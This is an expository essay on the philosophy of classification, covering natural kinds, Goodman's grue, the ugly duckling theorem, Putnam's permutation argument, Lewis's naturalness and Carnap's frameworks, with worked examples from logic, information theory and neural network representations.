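# Is There One True Ontology? Whether Useful Categories Must Be True

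## What it would mean for a set of categories to be true

An ontology is an inventory of the things that exist and their kinds. People and sciences have ontologies, and so, in a looser sense, does a machine that has learned to tell cats from dogs. A categorisation scheme divides a set of things into groups that people then name and reason about. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether just one such scheme is correct, several are, or schemes are only more or less useful.

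Ancient sailors grouped dolphins with fish, while modern biologists group them with mammals. The Roman writer Pliny the Elder arranged animals by where they live, and treated whales, sawfish and tuna together. Ignorance does not fully explain such groupings. Aristotle had already recorded in *The History of Animals* that dolphins and whales bear live young, and he found it hard to call the dolphin simply a land animal or a water animal, since it breathes air but also takes in water. In 1693 the English naturalist John Ray wrote that whales and dolphins share almost nothing with fish except habitat, outward shape, hairless skin and way of swimming, but he left them among the fish out of deference to common usage. Carl Linnaeus moved them to the mammals in 1758. Ray and Linnaeus agreed that these animals have lungs and bear live young, but classified them differently. Some writers still defend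 grouping them with fish.

The sentence "This dolphin has lungs" is true if the dolphin has lungs, but the word "fish" on its own is neither true nor false, because saying it makes no claim. Khalidi, in *Natural Categories and Human Kinds*, uses "category" for what belongs to our language and theories and "kind" for what belongs to the world. Even "dolphins are fish" has no truth value until speakers settle what "fish" covers. If the sailors use it for any finned animal that lives in water, they are right that dolphins are fish. If the biologists use it for backboned animals with gills, they are right to deny it, and the two groups do not contradict each other. Many people still feel that the biologists have found something the sailors missed, and "true category" is a loose name for it.

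### Three senses of "true category"

In the weakest sense, a set of categories is true if the statements people make with it are true. Phlogiston fails this test. Chemists once thought that this substance escaped from anything that burned, but it doesn't exist, so every report of its escape was false. Almost any category that has members will pass, however. In *Writing the Book of the World*, the philosopher Theodore Sider imagines a universe full of fluid, red in one half and blue in the other. Its observers have no words for red and blue. Instead, they divide the universe along a slanting plane and call everything on one side "bred" and everything on the other side "rue". Whatever they call bred is bred, so they make no false judgements. Sider concludes that they still have the wrong concepts, and that "truth is not enough" for a fully successful description. The weakest sense doesn't capture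 what these observers are missing.

A stronger claim is that the category's boundary follows a division that exists independently of us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) contrasts grouping all samples of zinc together, which follows nature, with grouping Trajan's column, the number two and Julius Caesar, which is arbitrary. "Culinary vegetables" and "cars manufactured in Germany" fall in between, since they are not arbitrary but reflect what people care about. Philosophers call grouping things by their natural divisions "carving nature at its joints", after a passage in Plato's *Phaedrus* that warns against hacking off parts like a clumsy butcher.

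Sider contrasts the words "bachelor" and "lithium". One community might use "bachelor" for any unmarried man, and another only for unmarried men who are eligible to marry. The pope is a bachelor in the first community's language but not in the second's, yet neither community understands the world better. A third community might use "lithium" as we do, except that they don't apply the word to the lithium in one region of Mars. That lithium is just like the rest, so they have separated things that belong together.

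For a division to hold regardless of us, the grouping must be independent of us, but the things grouped need not be. Laboratories have made elements that do not occur in nature, and these can still be natural kinds. Khalidi (2024), in *Natural Kinds*, extends the point to social life. Marriage exists by convention, yet in many societies unmarried men differ from married men in life expectancy, political views and rates of imprisonment, so they have more in common than being unmarried men. By contrast, round green things, such as Granny Smith apples, unripe oranges and some tennis balls, have nothing in common beyond being round and green. Some philosophers believe that goldness exists as an entity in addition to all the pieces of gold, but one can accept that the division between gold and other things is real without believing this.

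In the most demanding sense, a category is true if it belongs to the one complete inventory of the world. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* (2001) explains, realists think that "what objects and properties does the world contain?" has a single meaning, so a full answer would be a privileged description of everything. Sider believes in a privileged description, at least of the world's fundamental structure, and his candidates for it are certain concepts of physics, logic and mathematics. "Red" and "blue" come closer to that structure than "bred" and "rue" do, but colours are presumably not fundamental. "Fish" and "mammal" presumably aren't either, even if "mammal" follows a real division.

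One can accept the weakest sense and reject the most demanding one, as the philosopher Hilary Putnam did, according to Ben-Menahem in *The incoherence of metaphysical realism*. Putnam denied that there is a uniquely correct representation of the world, but held that once someone has chosen a description, what is true under it is objective.

### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Khalidi imagines an observer called Eve, who faces a jumble of individuals and after a period of close watching hits on a way of sorting them. Her scheme explains what the things do and lets her make surprising predictions. Then she begins to wonder whether these are the kinds to which the things really belong, or only a reflection of her own perspective. Someone in her position could be asking any of four questions:

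- Does the world have divisions of its own?
- Is there only one correct scheme?
- Can a scheme be true at all, or only better and worse for some purpose?
- When a scheme is useful, does its truth explain why?

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. For example, even if some divisions are real, more than one scheme could be correct. Biologists sort organisms into species by ancestry or breeding, but they also group organisms that consume dead organic matter as detritivores, which include worms, fungi and some bacteria. The two groupings cut across each other, and it is hard to see why only one of them could be real.

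A category can also be useful without matching a real division. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* gives the example of antisocial personality disorder, a diagnosis that most likely groups together very different people whose only common feature is some sort of criminal behaviour. A researcher looking for causes should want a better category, but the diagnosis may be good enough for someone who only needs to know who is likely to offend again.

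Whether a scheme of categories can be true is partly a question about words. Someone who believes in real divisions might reserve "true" for sentences and say that a scheme "fits" the world, which would make little difference to their view. The serious objection is that schemes can be judged only by how well they serve a purpose.

Four positions differ on what it would mean for a set of categories to be true. Unique realism is the view that exactly one set matches the world's real divisions. Pluralist realism is the view that the world has real divisions and that several sets each capture some of them. Pragmatism about categories is the view that a set can be judged only by how well it serves a purpose. Quantifier variance is the view that "there exists" has several equally good meanings, so rival lists of what exists can both be correct.

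| Position | Does the world have divisions of its own? | Is there only one correct scheme? | Can a scheme be true? | Does truth explain usefulness? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique realism | Yes | Yes | Yes, by matching the world's structure | Yes |
| Pluralist realism | Yes | No, several capture real divisions | Yes, each for the divisions it captures | Yes, within a given field of inquiry |
| Pragmatism about categories | Nothing turns on it | No, different purposes call for different schemes | No, only more or less useful | No |
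| Quantifier variance | Takes no stand | No, where two languages can state the same facts | Yes, its statements can be true in their own language | Not a preference between two such languages |

Pluralist realists and pragmatists would accept many of the same categories, but for different reasons. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, realists hold that a grouping is useful because its members share some objective property, while pragmatists require only that it be useful. Pragmatists grant that "water" and "hurricane" support better predictions than "things that make a noise when stepped on". Khalidi points out that if this is not because these categories correspond to something real, pragmatists need another explanation.

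Quantifier variance fits the table less neatly because it concerns existence claims, not kinds. Hirsch and Warren, in *Quantifier Variance*, count two languages as equivalent when each can express all the truth conditions the other can. In the strong form of the view, it is then pointless to ask which language better reflects reality. A bag of three coins might hold three objects in one language and seven in another that also counts combinations of coins, and both speakers would be right. Hirsch and Warren do not conclude that people create objects by talking, since humans invented the concept of a planet without inventing planets. They allow that there can be good practical reasons to prefer one of two equivalent languages, but its being truer cannot be one of them, which explains the last cell of the table.

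Eve also worries about how she could find out which divisions are real. John Locke seems to have thought that there might be real divisions in the fine structure of things, but that science was badly placed to discover them. Khalidi is more hopeful. He holds that nothing marks a category as authentic, so the best guide to which kinds exist is which categories do well in our best theories. That answer depends heavily on the link between usefulness and truth. If categories can succeed for reasons unrelated to real divisions, then Eve's successes are much weaker evidence than she hopes.

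### Tools from logic, probability and machine learning

The extension of a word is the set of things it applies to. A partition divides a set into groups so that each member falls into exactly one group. The sailors' partition of a shark, a tuna, a dolphin and a cow puts the first three together and leaves the cow by itself. The biologists' partition pairs the shark with the tuna and the dolphin with the cow. There are 15 ways to partition four things, and 115,975 ways to partition ten.

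Set theory does not rank these categories. Sider notes that in standard logic "is an electron" and "is an electron or a cow" each pick out a subset of the things under discussion, and neither subset has a special status. If one category is privileged, something other than set theory must make it so. LessWrong's *Ontology*, a reference page on a forum where people discuss AI, defines an ontology as a collection of sets of possible objects. On this definition, Alice and Bob understand each other about chairs because the set Alice calls chairs is nearly the same as the set Bob calls chairs. The page adds that an AI system's sets might differ greatly from ours.

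Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. Suppose someone picks one of the four animals at random. The uncertainty about which animal it is equals 2 bits. The uncertainty about the biologists' label is 1 bit, since the two labels are equally likely. The uncertainty about the sailors' label is about 0.81 bits, because sailors call three of the four animals "fish".

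Mutual information is the average number of bits by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. One can tell with certainty from the biologists' label whether the animal suckles its young, so that label carries the full 1 bit about the trait, while the sailors' label carries only 0.31 bits. The sailors' label carries more information about whether to look for the animal in the sea, 0.81 bits against 0.31 for the biologists' label. Which scheme is more informative therefore depends on what one wants to know. A realist will want to add more traits to the list, and the biologists' label is as informative about lungs and the four-chambered heart as it is about suckling.

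Two quantities are conditionally independent given a third if, for someone who knows the third, learning one of them gives no further information about the other. For example, a bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Someone draws a coin without looking and tosses it twice. Before the first toss, the chance of heads on the second is 50%. If the first toss comes up heads, that chance rises to 82%, because the coin is probably the one that favours heads. But for someone who already knows which coin it is, the first toss gives no further information about the second, so the tosses are conditionally independent given the type of coin.

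A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, and applies a fixed rule, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Training changes the weights little by little until the outputs are close to the right answers on a large set of examples. For example, a network might take the brightness of every pixel in a photograph and output the probability that the photograph shows a dolphin.

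The list of numbers at some layer in between is the network's representation of that photograph. Real lists have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough for an illustration. Suppose a dolphin photograph gives (0.9, 0.1, 0.7), a tuna (0.8, 0.2, 0.7) and a cow (0.1, 0.9, 0.6). The dolphin's list is about 0.14 from the tuna's and 1.14 from the cow's, so this layer groups dolphins roughly as the sailors did. Nobody programmed that grouping, so researchers have to infer a network's categories from lists like these.

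## Why some groupings must count as better than others

Standard logic does not rank one category above another. Between the 1940s and the 1980s, Nelson Goodman, Satosi Watanabe and Hilary Putnam separately showed what would go wrong if nothing else ranked them either. Past observations would support contradictory predictions equally well, any two things would be as alike as any other two, and a word could refer to almost anything. Their arguments do not establish where a ranking comes from. Realists look for its source in the world, and pragmatists in human habits and purposes.

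### Goodman's "grue"

Goodman, an American philosopher, made up the word "grue". An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen date, or if it is blue and nobody does. If the date is the start of 2030, a green emerald that someone examined in 1990 is grue, and so is a blue sapphire that nobody examines until 2031. Neither stone has to change colour in 2030 to stay grue.

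Every emerald examined so far is green. Each is also grue, because people examined it before 2030. The observations therefore fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, and so will any green emerald found and examined before 2030. The two generalisations conflict over an emerald first examined in 2031, which will be green according to the first and blue according to the second. Nobody seriously expects it to be blue. Goodman called a generalisation "projectible" if people may properly extend it to new cases, and asked why "all emeralds are green" is projectible when "all emeralds are grue" is not.

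David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that past regularities do not by themselves justify predictions. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, points out that Goodman accepted this and raised a different problem. Even people who have given up on justifying induction still treat some generalisations as reasonable and others as absurd, and it is disturbing if they cannot explain the rule they are using. Scientists face the same difficulty, since they can rescue almost any theory by supposing that an instrument malfunctioned on a particular day.

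The obvious objection to "grue" is that its definition mentions a date, unlike that of "green". Goodman replied with a second word, "bleen", which swaps the two colours. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention a date to define "green".

| Word | Meaning for people who start with green and blue | Meaning for people who start with grue and bleen |
|---|---|---|
| Grue | Green and examined before 2030, or blue and not examined before 2030 | Needs no definition |
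| Bleen | Blue and examined before 2030, or green and not examined before 2030 | Needs no definition |
| Green | Needs no definition | Grue and examined before 2030, or bleen and not examined before 2030 |
| Blue | Needs no definition | Bleen and examined before 2030, or grue and not examined before 2030 |

For example, a green emerald first examined in 2031 is bleen, and by the definition in the right-hand column, it is green because it is bleen and nobody examined it before 2030. A rule against words that mention times does not help. *Goodman's new riddle of induction* explains that "grue" does not itself refer to a time, and that if the rule covers every word that could be analysed using such a reference, it covers all words.

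Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, argues that this symmetry is the only new element in Goodman's riddle, and that it also defeats the riddle. If the symmetry is perfect, the two languages may just be two notations for the same facts, and no theory of induction should have to choose between them. If some further fact breaks the symmetry, a theory of induction can use that fact. To keep the symmetry perfect, a defender of grue would have to redefine wavelengths, grass and everything else connected with colour in the same way. Someone who merely expects blue emeralds in 2031, and leaves the rest of science unchanged, disagrees with everyone else about what a spectrometer will show. That person's forecast must be worse for some reason other than the logical form of the word "grue".

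### The ugly duckling theorem

In *Epistemological Relativity* (1986), Watanabe presented grue and his own ugly duckling theorem as cases of one general theorem. According to the ugly duckling theorem, if people measure similarity by counting shared properties, and count every possible property, a swan is as similar to an ugly duckling as to another swan.

Here, a grouping is any selection from the shark, the tuna, the dolphin and the cow that a single word might apply to. Groupings can overlap, unlike the groups in a partition. Each animal is either in a given grouping or out of it, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 groupings, including the empty one and the one with all four animals.

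The dolphin and the tuna share a grouping if it contains them both. Such a grouping may or may not include the shark, and may or may not include the cow, so the dolphin and the tuna share 2 × 2 = 4 groupings. These contain the two alone, the two with the shark, the two with the cow, and all four animals. The dolphin and the cow also share 4, because the shark and the tuna can each be included or left out. The same is true of every pair, and each pair also has 4 groupings with only the first animal, 4 with only the second and 4 with neither. In general, any two of n objects share 2ⁿ⁻² of the 2ⁿ groupings.

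In *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, Blumson measures the similarity of two things by dividing the number of properties they share by the number that at least one of them has. Here that is 4 out of 12, so every pair is one-third similar. The philosophers James Maclaurin and Kim Sterelny, whom Blumson cites, come close to accepting this. They argued that if any characteristic counts, a horse fly, a fruit fly and a bee are all equally alike, and concluded that classifying living things by overall similarity is hopeless.

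Blumson finds that several principled versions of the natural reply, which is to count only real properties and ignore arbitrary groupings, fail. Ignoring properties that nothing has removes only the empty grouping, which no pair shared anyway. Counting only the most specific properties, each of which fits just one of the four animals, leaves no two animals with anything in common.

The Australian philosopher David Armstrong accepted properties formed with "and", as long as something has them, but rejected those formed with "or" or "not". Suppose a tile is red and square, and red and square are both real properties. Then "red and square" is a real property too. But "red" is logically equivalent to "red, or both red and square", which joins two properties with "or". Armstrong's rule therefore excludes red, unless red and "red and square" are the same property. The same reasoning applies to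 square. It follows that each thing has only one property, and that two different things never share any.

Blumson's own solution is to keep all the properties but give them different weights. Suppose "lives in the sea" has a weight of 3, "suckles its young" has a weight of 1, and nothing else counts. Then the dolphin shares a weight of 3 with the tuna and only 1 with the cow, so it is more like the tuna. If the weights are swapped, it is more like the cow. Logic does not determine these weights. Even if red, orange, yellow and purple all matter equally, "red or orange" should count for more than "yellow or purple", because red and orange look alike. Goodman thought the weights reflect what is important to people, while the American philosopher David Lewis thought they reflect something objective. The theorem is compatible with both views, since weights from either source would block the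 absurd conclusion.

### Putnam's permutation argument

Putnam applied similar reasoning to reference, the relation between a word and what it stands for. Imagine a world with only three objects: a cat called Nana, a dog called Fido and a cherry called Bing. Fido chases Nana, and there is no other chasing. We can reinterpret the language by replacing the cat with the cherry, the dog with the cat, and the cherry with the dog.

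| Expression | Usual interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Nana" | The cat | The cherry |
| "Fido" | The dog | The cat |
| "Bing" | The cherry | The dog |
| "is a cat" | The cat | The cherry |
| "is an animal" | The cat and the dog | The cherry and the cat |
| "chases" | Links the dog to the cat | Links the cat to the cherry |

"Nana is a cat" is true on both the usual interpretation and the permuted one, where "Nana" refers to the cherry and "is a cat" applies to the cherry. "Bing is an animal" is false on both, since the permuted "Bing" refers to the dog and the permuted "animal" does not apply to the dog. "Fido chases Nana" stays true because the permuted "chases" stands for a different relation, one that links the cat to the cherry without the cat running after it.

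The swap preserves the truth value of every sentence of the language. An object belongs to the original set exactly when its replacement belongs to the new set, so simple sentences keep their truth values. Sentences built with "not", "and" or "or" do too, because their truth depends only on the truth of their parts. "Every" and "some" concern all three objects, and the swap only rearranges them, so "Every cat is an animal" is still true.

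Speakers who accept and reject the same sentences also act on the same ones. Neither the truth of those sentences nor the success of people who rely on them can show whether "animal" covers the cat and the dog or the cherry and the cat. Three named objects allow 5 such reinterpretations, and ten allow more than 3.6 million.

Putnam also had a more sweeping version, which Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, sums up as the premise that almost any world can satisfy almost any theory. If the theory is consistent and the world contains enough things, there is always some way to assign things to words that makes the theory true. If the only rule for assigning them is that our theory should come out true, an ideal theory could hardly be false. According to PhilPapers' *the model theoretic argument*, Putnam did not believe that reference is so indeterminate, but intended the absurd result to refute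 metaphysical realism, on which even an ideal theory might be wrong about the world.

W. V. Quine, Goodman's colleague at Harvard, reached a similar result using what he called proxy functions, which pair each object with a different object that stands in for it. For example, the stand-in for a rabbit might be everything in the universe except that rabbit. If we reinterpret "is a rabbit" as "is everything except some rabbit" and change the meanings of all other words to match, every sentence keeps its truth value. Quine concluded that evidence bears only on the structure of a theory and doesn't determine which objects the theory is about, much as two statistical models can make the same predictions with different latent variables.

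### Habit, evolution and the geometry of concepts

Goodman's own answer to the riddle was entrenchment. People have used "green" in many successful predictions and "grue" in almost none, so "green" is more entrenched and is the word to project. The ranking therefore depends on human practice, and a community that had always predicted with "grue" would be entitled to expect blue emeralds.

Scorzato also doubts that anyone could measure entrenchment, since it is unclear whether a home experiment repeated thousands of times a day should count for as much as one that took twenty years to prepare at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Even where the record is clear, the more entrenched theory can be the worse one. Scientists prefer a simple new theory to a more entrenched old one that fits the data equally well but has a long list of ad hoc corrections. Entrenchment doesn't help with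 permutation either, since people have used "cat" in the same sentences whether the word refers to cats or cherries.

Quine held that people are born with a sense of similarity, which he pictured as a space in which some things lie closer together than others. Without this sense, a child could not learn a word from examples, because any new object resembles the examples in some way. He used natural selection to explain why people's sense of similarity suits the world, since animals that grouped things badly tended to die before they could reproduce.

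This explains well why people find green simpler than grue, but it does not show that they are right. An animal that expected blue emeralds from 2030 would have done just as well up to now, so natural selection could not have eliminated it. Our inborn sense of similarity also has little to do with the categories of advanced science. Putnam made this point against the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who had suggested that some hypotheses are innate. "Quark", for instance, is a very successful category that is not innate.

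Even so, starting from similarity may be partly right. Olson argues in *Similarity, Properties and Concepts* that anyone who explains similarity by a shared property or concept has no satisfying answer to a sceptic who projects grue. Grue things, after all, share the concept of being grue.

The Swedish philosopher Peter Gärdenfors made the idea of a similarity space more exact. In his conceptual spaces, each dimension is a quality such as hue, brightness or temperature, each object is a point, and similar objects are close together. A region is convex if every point between any two of its points is also inside it. Gärdenfors proposed that natural properties occupy convex regions. Green meets this condition because any shade between two greens is also green.

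Grue fails this test because a thing that lies between two grue things may not be grue. Suppose one dimension is the year in which someone first examines a thing, and the other is the wavelength of its light. A green thing first examined in 2021, at 530 nanometres, is grue, and so is a blue thing first examined in 2031, at 470 nanometres. A thing first examined in 2029, at 482 nanometres, lies four-fifths of the way from the first point to the second. It is not grue, because it is blue and someone examined it before 2030.

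The weakness of this test is that it presupposes the dimensions. In a space whose axes are grueness and time, green is the property that splits in two. Scorzato adds that convexity is too strict a test of which theories to project, because science relies on quantities that no one can measure, such as the wave function of a quark, and there is no clear way to decide what lies between what for these quantities. He also finds it too lax, because one can build an absurd theory entirely out of convex properties by stating a crude law and adding a long list of exceptions.

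### Simplicity and the choice of language

Another reply is that "all emeralds are green" is the simpler hypothesis. Mathematicians measure simplicity by description length. The complexity of data x in a programming language A, written K_A(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program in A that produces x. This length depends on the language, and "all emeralds are green" would be the longer hypothesis in a language that has only "grue" and "bleen".

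In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin showed that this dependence has a limit. For any two general-purpose programming languages A and B, there is a constant c such that, for all x,

|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c

The proof uses a translator, a program in A that can run any program in B. Putting it in front of the shortest B program for x gives an A program for x that is longer only by the length of the translator. The same works in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer translator. Since c does not depend on x, the choice of language hardly matters for very large amounts of data. If c is 1,000 bits and the shortest program is a million bits long, switching languages changes the length by at most 0.1%.

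For short hypotheses, however, the constant c can determine which one is favoured. Suppose that the green hypothesis takes 20 bits and the grue hypothesis 60 bits in one language, and that the lengths are reversed in another. The theorem allows this if c is at least 40. In Solomonoff's theory of induction, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's prior probability, so a 40-bit difference makes green about a trillion times more probable than grue in the first language, and the reverse in the second. Evidence can correct a bad prior only if the hypotheses predict different observations. Green and grue predict the same observations until 2030, so no number of emeralds observed before then can correct it. The constant also has no upper limit, since someone can always invent a stranger language.

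Scorzato's extreme example is a new quantity, Ξ, defined to equal zero exactly when all the laws of a theory hold. Anyone can then state the whole theory as "Ξ = 0", and every theory can be reduced to one very short law in this way. Scorzato concludes that complexity cannot help us choose between theories unless something restricts the choice of language, and proposes that measurement should do so.

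The proposal starts from the form of a direct measurement. A thermometer reading can be 20 ± 1 °C, but a single reading is never "either 20 ± 1 or 30 ± 1". In Gärdenfors's terms, the range of error is convex. Suppose someone measures the colour of a new emerald around midnight at the start of 2030, with a slightly inaccurate clock. In terms of colour and time, the result is one small box. In terms of grue and bleen, the box splits into two separate pieces, because the emerald is grue before midnight and bleen after it. People can find out whether something is grue only indirectly, by combining a colour reading with a clock reading.

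A defender of grue might claim to have an instrument that detects grueness directly. To give convex results, the instrument would have to report either a wider range than the real uncertainty, which loses accuracy, or a narrower one, which will sometimes be wrong. The defender's only other option is to postulate a new measurable quantity and new physical laws, which makes the theory longer. Scorzato therefore defines a theory's complexity as the length of its assumptions in the shortest equivalent version. Two versions count as equivalent only if they are logically equivalent and allow the same measurements with the same precision, and "Ξ = 0" usually fails the second condition.

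The same point applies outside physics. According to a German joke, the city of Bielefeld does not exist, and everyone who claims to have lived there is lying. A believer could shorten this theory by defining "Ξ-people" as everyone except those who claim to have lived in Bielefeld, and assuming that Ξ-people rarely lie. But historical records and surveys are about people, not Ξ-people. To use the new word throughout history and science, the believer would have to find out whether each person in every study had ever claimed to have lived in Bielefeld.

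Scorzato's paper adds a definite asymmetry between green and grue that does not rely on habit or instinct. The asymmetry depends heavily on the notion of direct measurement. Scorzato lets each theory specify what counts as a direct measurement, provided that the results are convex. Someone who doubts that ordinary quantities are privileged could question this step, because Scorzato accepts that such assumptions can be tested only together with the rest of a theory. Scorzato aims only to describe how scientists choose theories and does not claim that the theories they choose are more likely to be true, so a pragmatist could accept the whole argument.

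### Lewis's naturalness

Lewis gave the realist answer in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). He allowed that there is a property for every class of things, however miscellaneous, but complained that such properties "carve reality at the joints -- and everywhere else as well." He therefore proposed that a small minority of them are natural. Things resemble each other because they share natural properties, and natural properties are the ones that matter to what things can cause. These properties would still be natural if people had different interests, or if there were no people.

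Naturalness comes in degrees. Lewis expected physics to discover the perfectly natural properties, and suggested mass and charge as examples. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, he held that one property is more natural than another if it has a shorter and simpler definition in terms of the perfectly natural ones. Lewis ranked the class of silver things as more natural than the class of metal things, with green things below both and grue things lower still. Even grue things rank far above most classes, which are so miscellaneous that any definition of them would be enormously long.

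This ranking answers Watanabe by supplying the weights, and it answers Goodman if people should project the more natural of two properties. It also solves the problem with simplicity, because the world determines the language in which to measure length. But Sider, who extends naturalness to the quantifier "there exists", points out that green and grue may both need infinitely long definitions in terms of fundamental physics, which would make them equally natural by this measure. Even if green is more natural than grue, that doesn't explain why emeralds keep resembling each other in natural respects. The philosopher Richard Boyd looked for the explanation in causal mechanisms.

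Lewis also used naturalness against Putnam, in a view that philosophers now call reference magnetism. On this view, the correct interpretation of a language strikes the best balance between making the speakers' theory true and assigning natural classes to their words. In the world of three objects, the permuted "animal" covers a cat and a cherry but not a dog. Both interpretations make the same sentences true, but the usual one is correct because it assigns more natural classes. As the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out, Lewis's main concern was whether whole sentences can be false. If interpretations may use only fairly natural classes, a theory is no longer true just because some bizarre interpretation fits it.

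The ranking does not remove all indeterminacy. Lewis conceded that a rabbit's attached parts are almost as natural a referent as the rabbit. There are also strange interpretations on which words refer to numbers. These are not permutations of the usual interpretation, so it is harder to show that they need longer definitions.

Putnam's answer to every proposal of this sort was that it is "just more theory". Suppose someone says that "cat" refers to cats because cats cause people to use the word. That explanation consists of sentences, and a permutation can reinterpret "cause" and "refers" along with everything else. The explanation will still be true, and "cat" will still apply to cherries. If Lewis says that words refer to natural classes, Putnam can reinterpret "natural" in the same way.

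Lewis replied that Putnam had misunderstood the constraint. An interpretation qualifies only if the classes it assigns to words really are natural, and making the sentence "words refer to natural classes" true is not enough. Lewis admitted that this reply would not silence a determined sceptic, who can ask what each word of it refers to, and then ask the same about the next reply. But he thought a person could lose a debate under those rules and still be right.

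Lewis also traced Putnam's objection to the mistaken assumption that people stipulate how their words refer. If they did, every constraint on reference would be one more thing they say or think, and Putnam could reinterpret it. Lewis concluded that what people say and think does not even settle how reference works. Putnam's defenders answer that even if some constraint exists, realists must still give a substantial and believable account of it.

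Putnam called Lewis's privileged classes "spooky" and "medieval-sounding", and said that they conflict with physicalism, the view that everything is physical. Lewis thought the opposite, because physicists claim to discover which properties are fundamental, and that claim has no content if no property is more fundamental than any other. Dorr and Hawthorne report in *Naturalness* that some philosophers have taken up the notion of privileged classes enthusiastically, while others see it as a serious wrong turn for metaphysics.

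Lewis's argument is a stronger case for some constraint on reference than for naturalness in particular. He was convinced that a theory can pass every test and still be false, and inferred that something must limit what words refer to, "whether or not we can find out what it is". Naturalness was the candidate he was inclined to favour. Many philosophers prefer a causal constraint, and *No Work For a Theory of Universals* (2015) develops versions of several of Lewis's theories, including his theory of reference, that don't use natural properties.

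## Whether two different inventories of the world can both be correct

Watanabe's theorem and Putnam's permutation argument both start from a fixed set of objects and leave open only how to group them. Philosophers also disagree about which objects exist. Manley (2009), in *Metametaphysics*, describes an experiment suggested by the philosopher Eli Hirsch, who asks people to clench a hand and consider whether an object called a fist has just come into existence. Someone who says yes and someone who says no can agree about the position of every finger. Many people feel that the two don't really disagree about anything. If that is right, inventories with and without fists could both be correct.

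### Carnap's two kinds of existence question

Rudolf Carnap, a member of the Vienna Circle of philosophers, gave this idea its classic form in *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology* (1950). He used the term "linguistic framework" for a set of rules for talking about some kind of thing, such as physical objects or numbers. Someone who has adopted a framework can ask internal questions, such as "Is there a white piece of paper on my desk?", which they can answer by looking, or "Is there a prime number greater than a hundred?", which they can answer with a short calculation. An external question is whether physical things or numbers as a whole are real.

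Carnap thought that external questions, taken literally, have no answer. He held that being real in the scientific sense means having a place in a framework, so the concept does not apply to the framework itself. He also could not think of any evidence about whether numbers exist that both sides would accept as relevant. He thought we can only ask the practical question of whether to adopt a way of speaking, and the answer depends on how efficient, fruitful and simple it is.

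Facts still bear on the choice of a framework. Every measurement gives a rational number, so physicists could do without the other real numbers, but then the diagonal of a square with sides of length 1 would have no length. Carnap wrote that if a ball really did move out of a sealed box at a séance, it might be advisable to describe space with four coordinates. But he thought the efficiency of talking about things was only a reason to keep talking that way, not evidence that the world of things is real. His pragmatism applied only to whole frameworks, and he still wanted evidence for claims made inside them, such as the claim that there are electrons.

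Quine (1951), in *On Carnap's Views on Ontology*, first attacked the distinction through the letters logicians use as variables. Some formal languages use one style of letter for numbers and another for physical things. There, "Are there numbers?" is about whether a whole range is empty, and the rules guarantee that it is not. In other languages the same letters range over everything, so "Are there numbers?" is about part of the range, like "Are there black swans?" Mathematicians switch between these notations for convenience, so Quine thought nothing important could depend on the difference.

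Quine granted that Carnap could rely instead on the distinction between analytic statements, which are true because of what their words mean, and synthetic ones, whose truth also depends on the facts. But he rejected that distinction too. In his view, we test science as a whole against experience, and "there are physical objects" differs from "there are black swans" only in being further from observation. He agreed that people choose a framework for its convenience, but only if the same is true of every scientific hypothesis.

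Bird (2003), in *Carnap's internal and external questions*, argues that Quine's criticisms leave Carnap's central points untouched. Morris (2023), in *Carnap and Quine on Ontology and Categories*, thinks that Quine understood Carnap's external questions correctly but was wrong to treat the internal answers to them as trivial. Even if Quine is right that evidence bears on inventories, it can favour one over another only if they lead people to expect different things, and in Putnam's best-known example they do not.

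### Three objects or seven

Imagine a tiny world that contains three individuals, a, b and c. The first is red and the other two are black. Clara counts three objects. Piotr accepts mereology, a theory of parts and wholes that the Polish logician Stanisław Leśniewski developed in the 1910s. He believes that any two objects have a sum, a further object made up of both, so he counts seven objects: a, b, c, a + b, a + c, b + c and a + b + c. As with Watanabe's groupings of animals, n individuals give 2ⁿ combinations, one of which is empty, so Piotr counts 2ⁿ − 1 objects. With ten individuals, he would count 1,023.

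Piotr says there is an object that is partly red and partly black, and Clara says there isn't. They seem to contradict each other, but each can translate what the other says. Piotr can take Clara's "object" to mean "object with no smaller parts". Clara can take Piotr's talk of one sum to be about several individuals at once. For her, his "there is an object" becomes "there are one or more objects", and his "x is part of y" becomes "each of these objects is one of those".

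| Speaker | Original sentence | The other speaker's translation |
|---|---|---|
| Clara | There are exactly three objects. | Exactly three objects have no smaller parts. |
| Clara | No object is partly red and partly black. | No object without smaller parts is partly red and partly black. |
| Piotr | There are exactly seven objects. | There are exactly seven ways to choose one or more objects. |
| Piotr | Some object is partly red and partly black. | There are some objects, at least one of them red and at least one black. |
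| Piotr | a is part of a + b. | a is one of a and b. |
| Piotr | Any two objects have a sum. | If one can choose some objects, and can choose some others, one can choose all of them together. |

Every sentence in the table is true in the language of the person who says it. Piotr's basic assumption about sums translates into something Clara finds too obvious to mention. Translating a sentence into the other language and back gives a sentence equivalent to the original. Clara's "There are exactly three objects" becomes Piotr's "Exactly three objects have no smaller parts", which she would translate as "There are exactly three choices that contain no smaller choice". Those are the choices of a single object, so the sentence is equivalent to her original.

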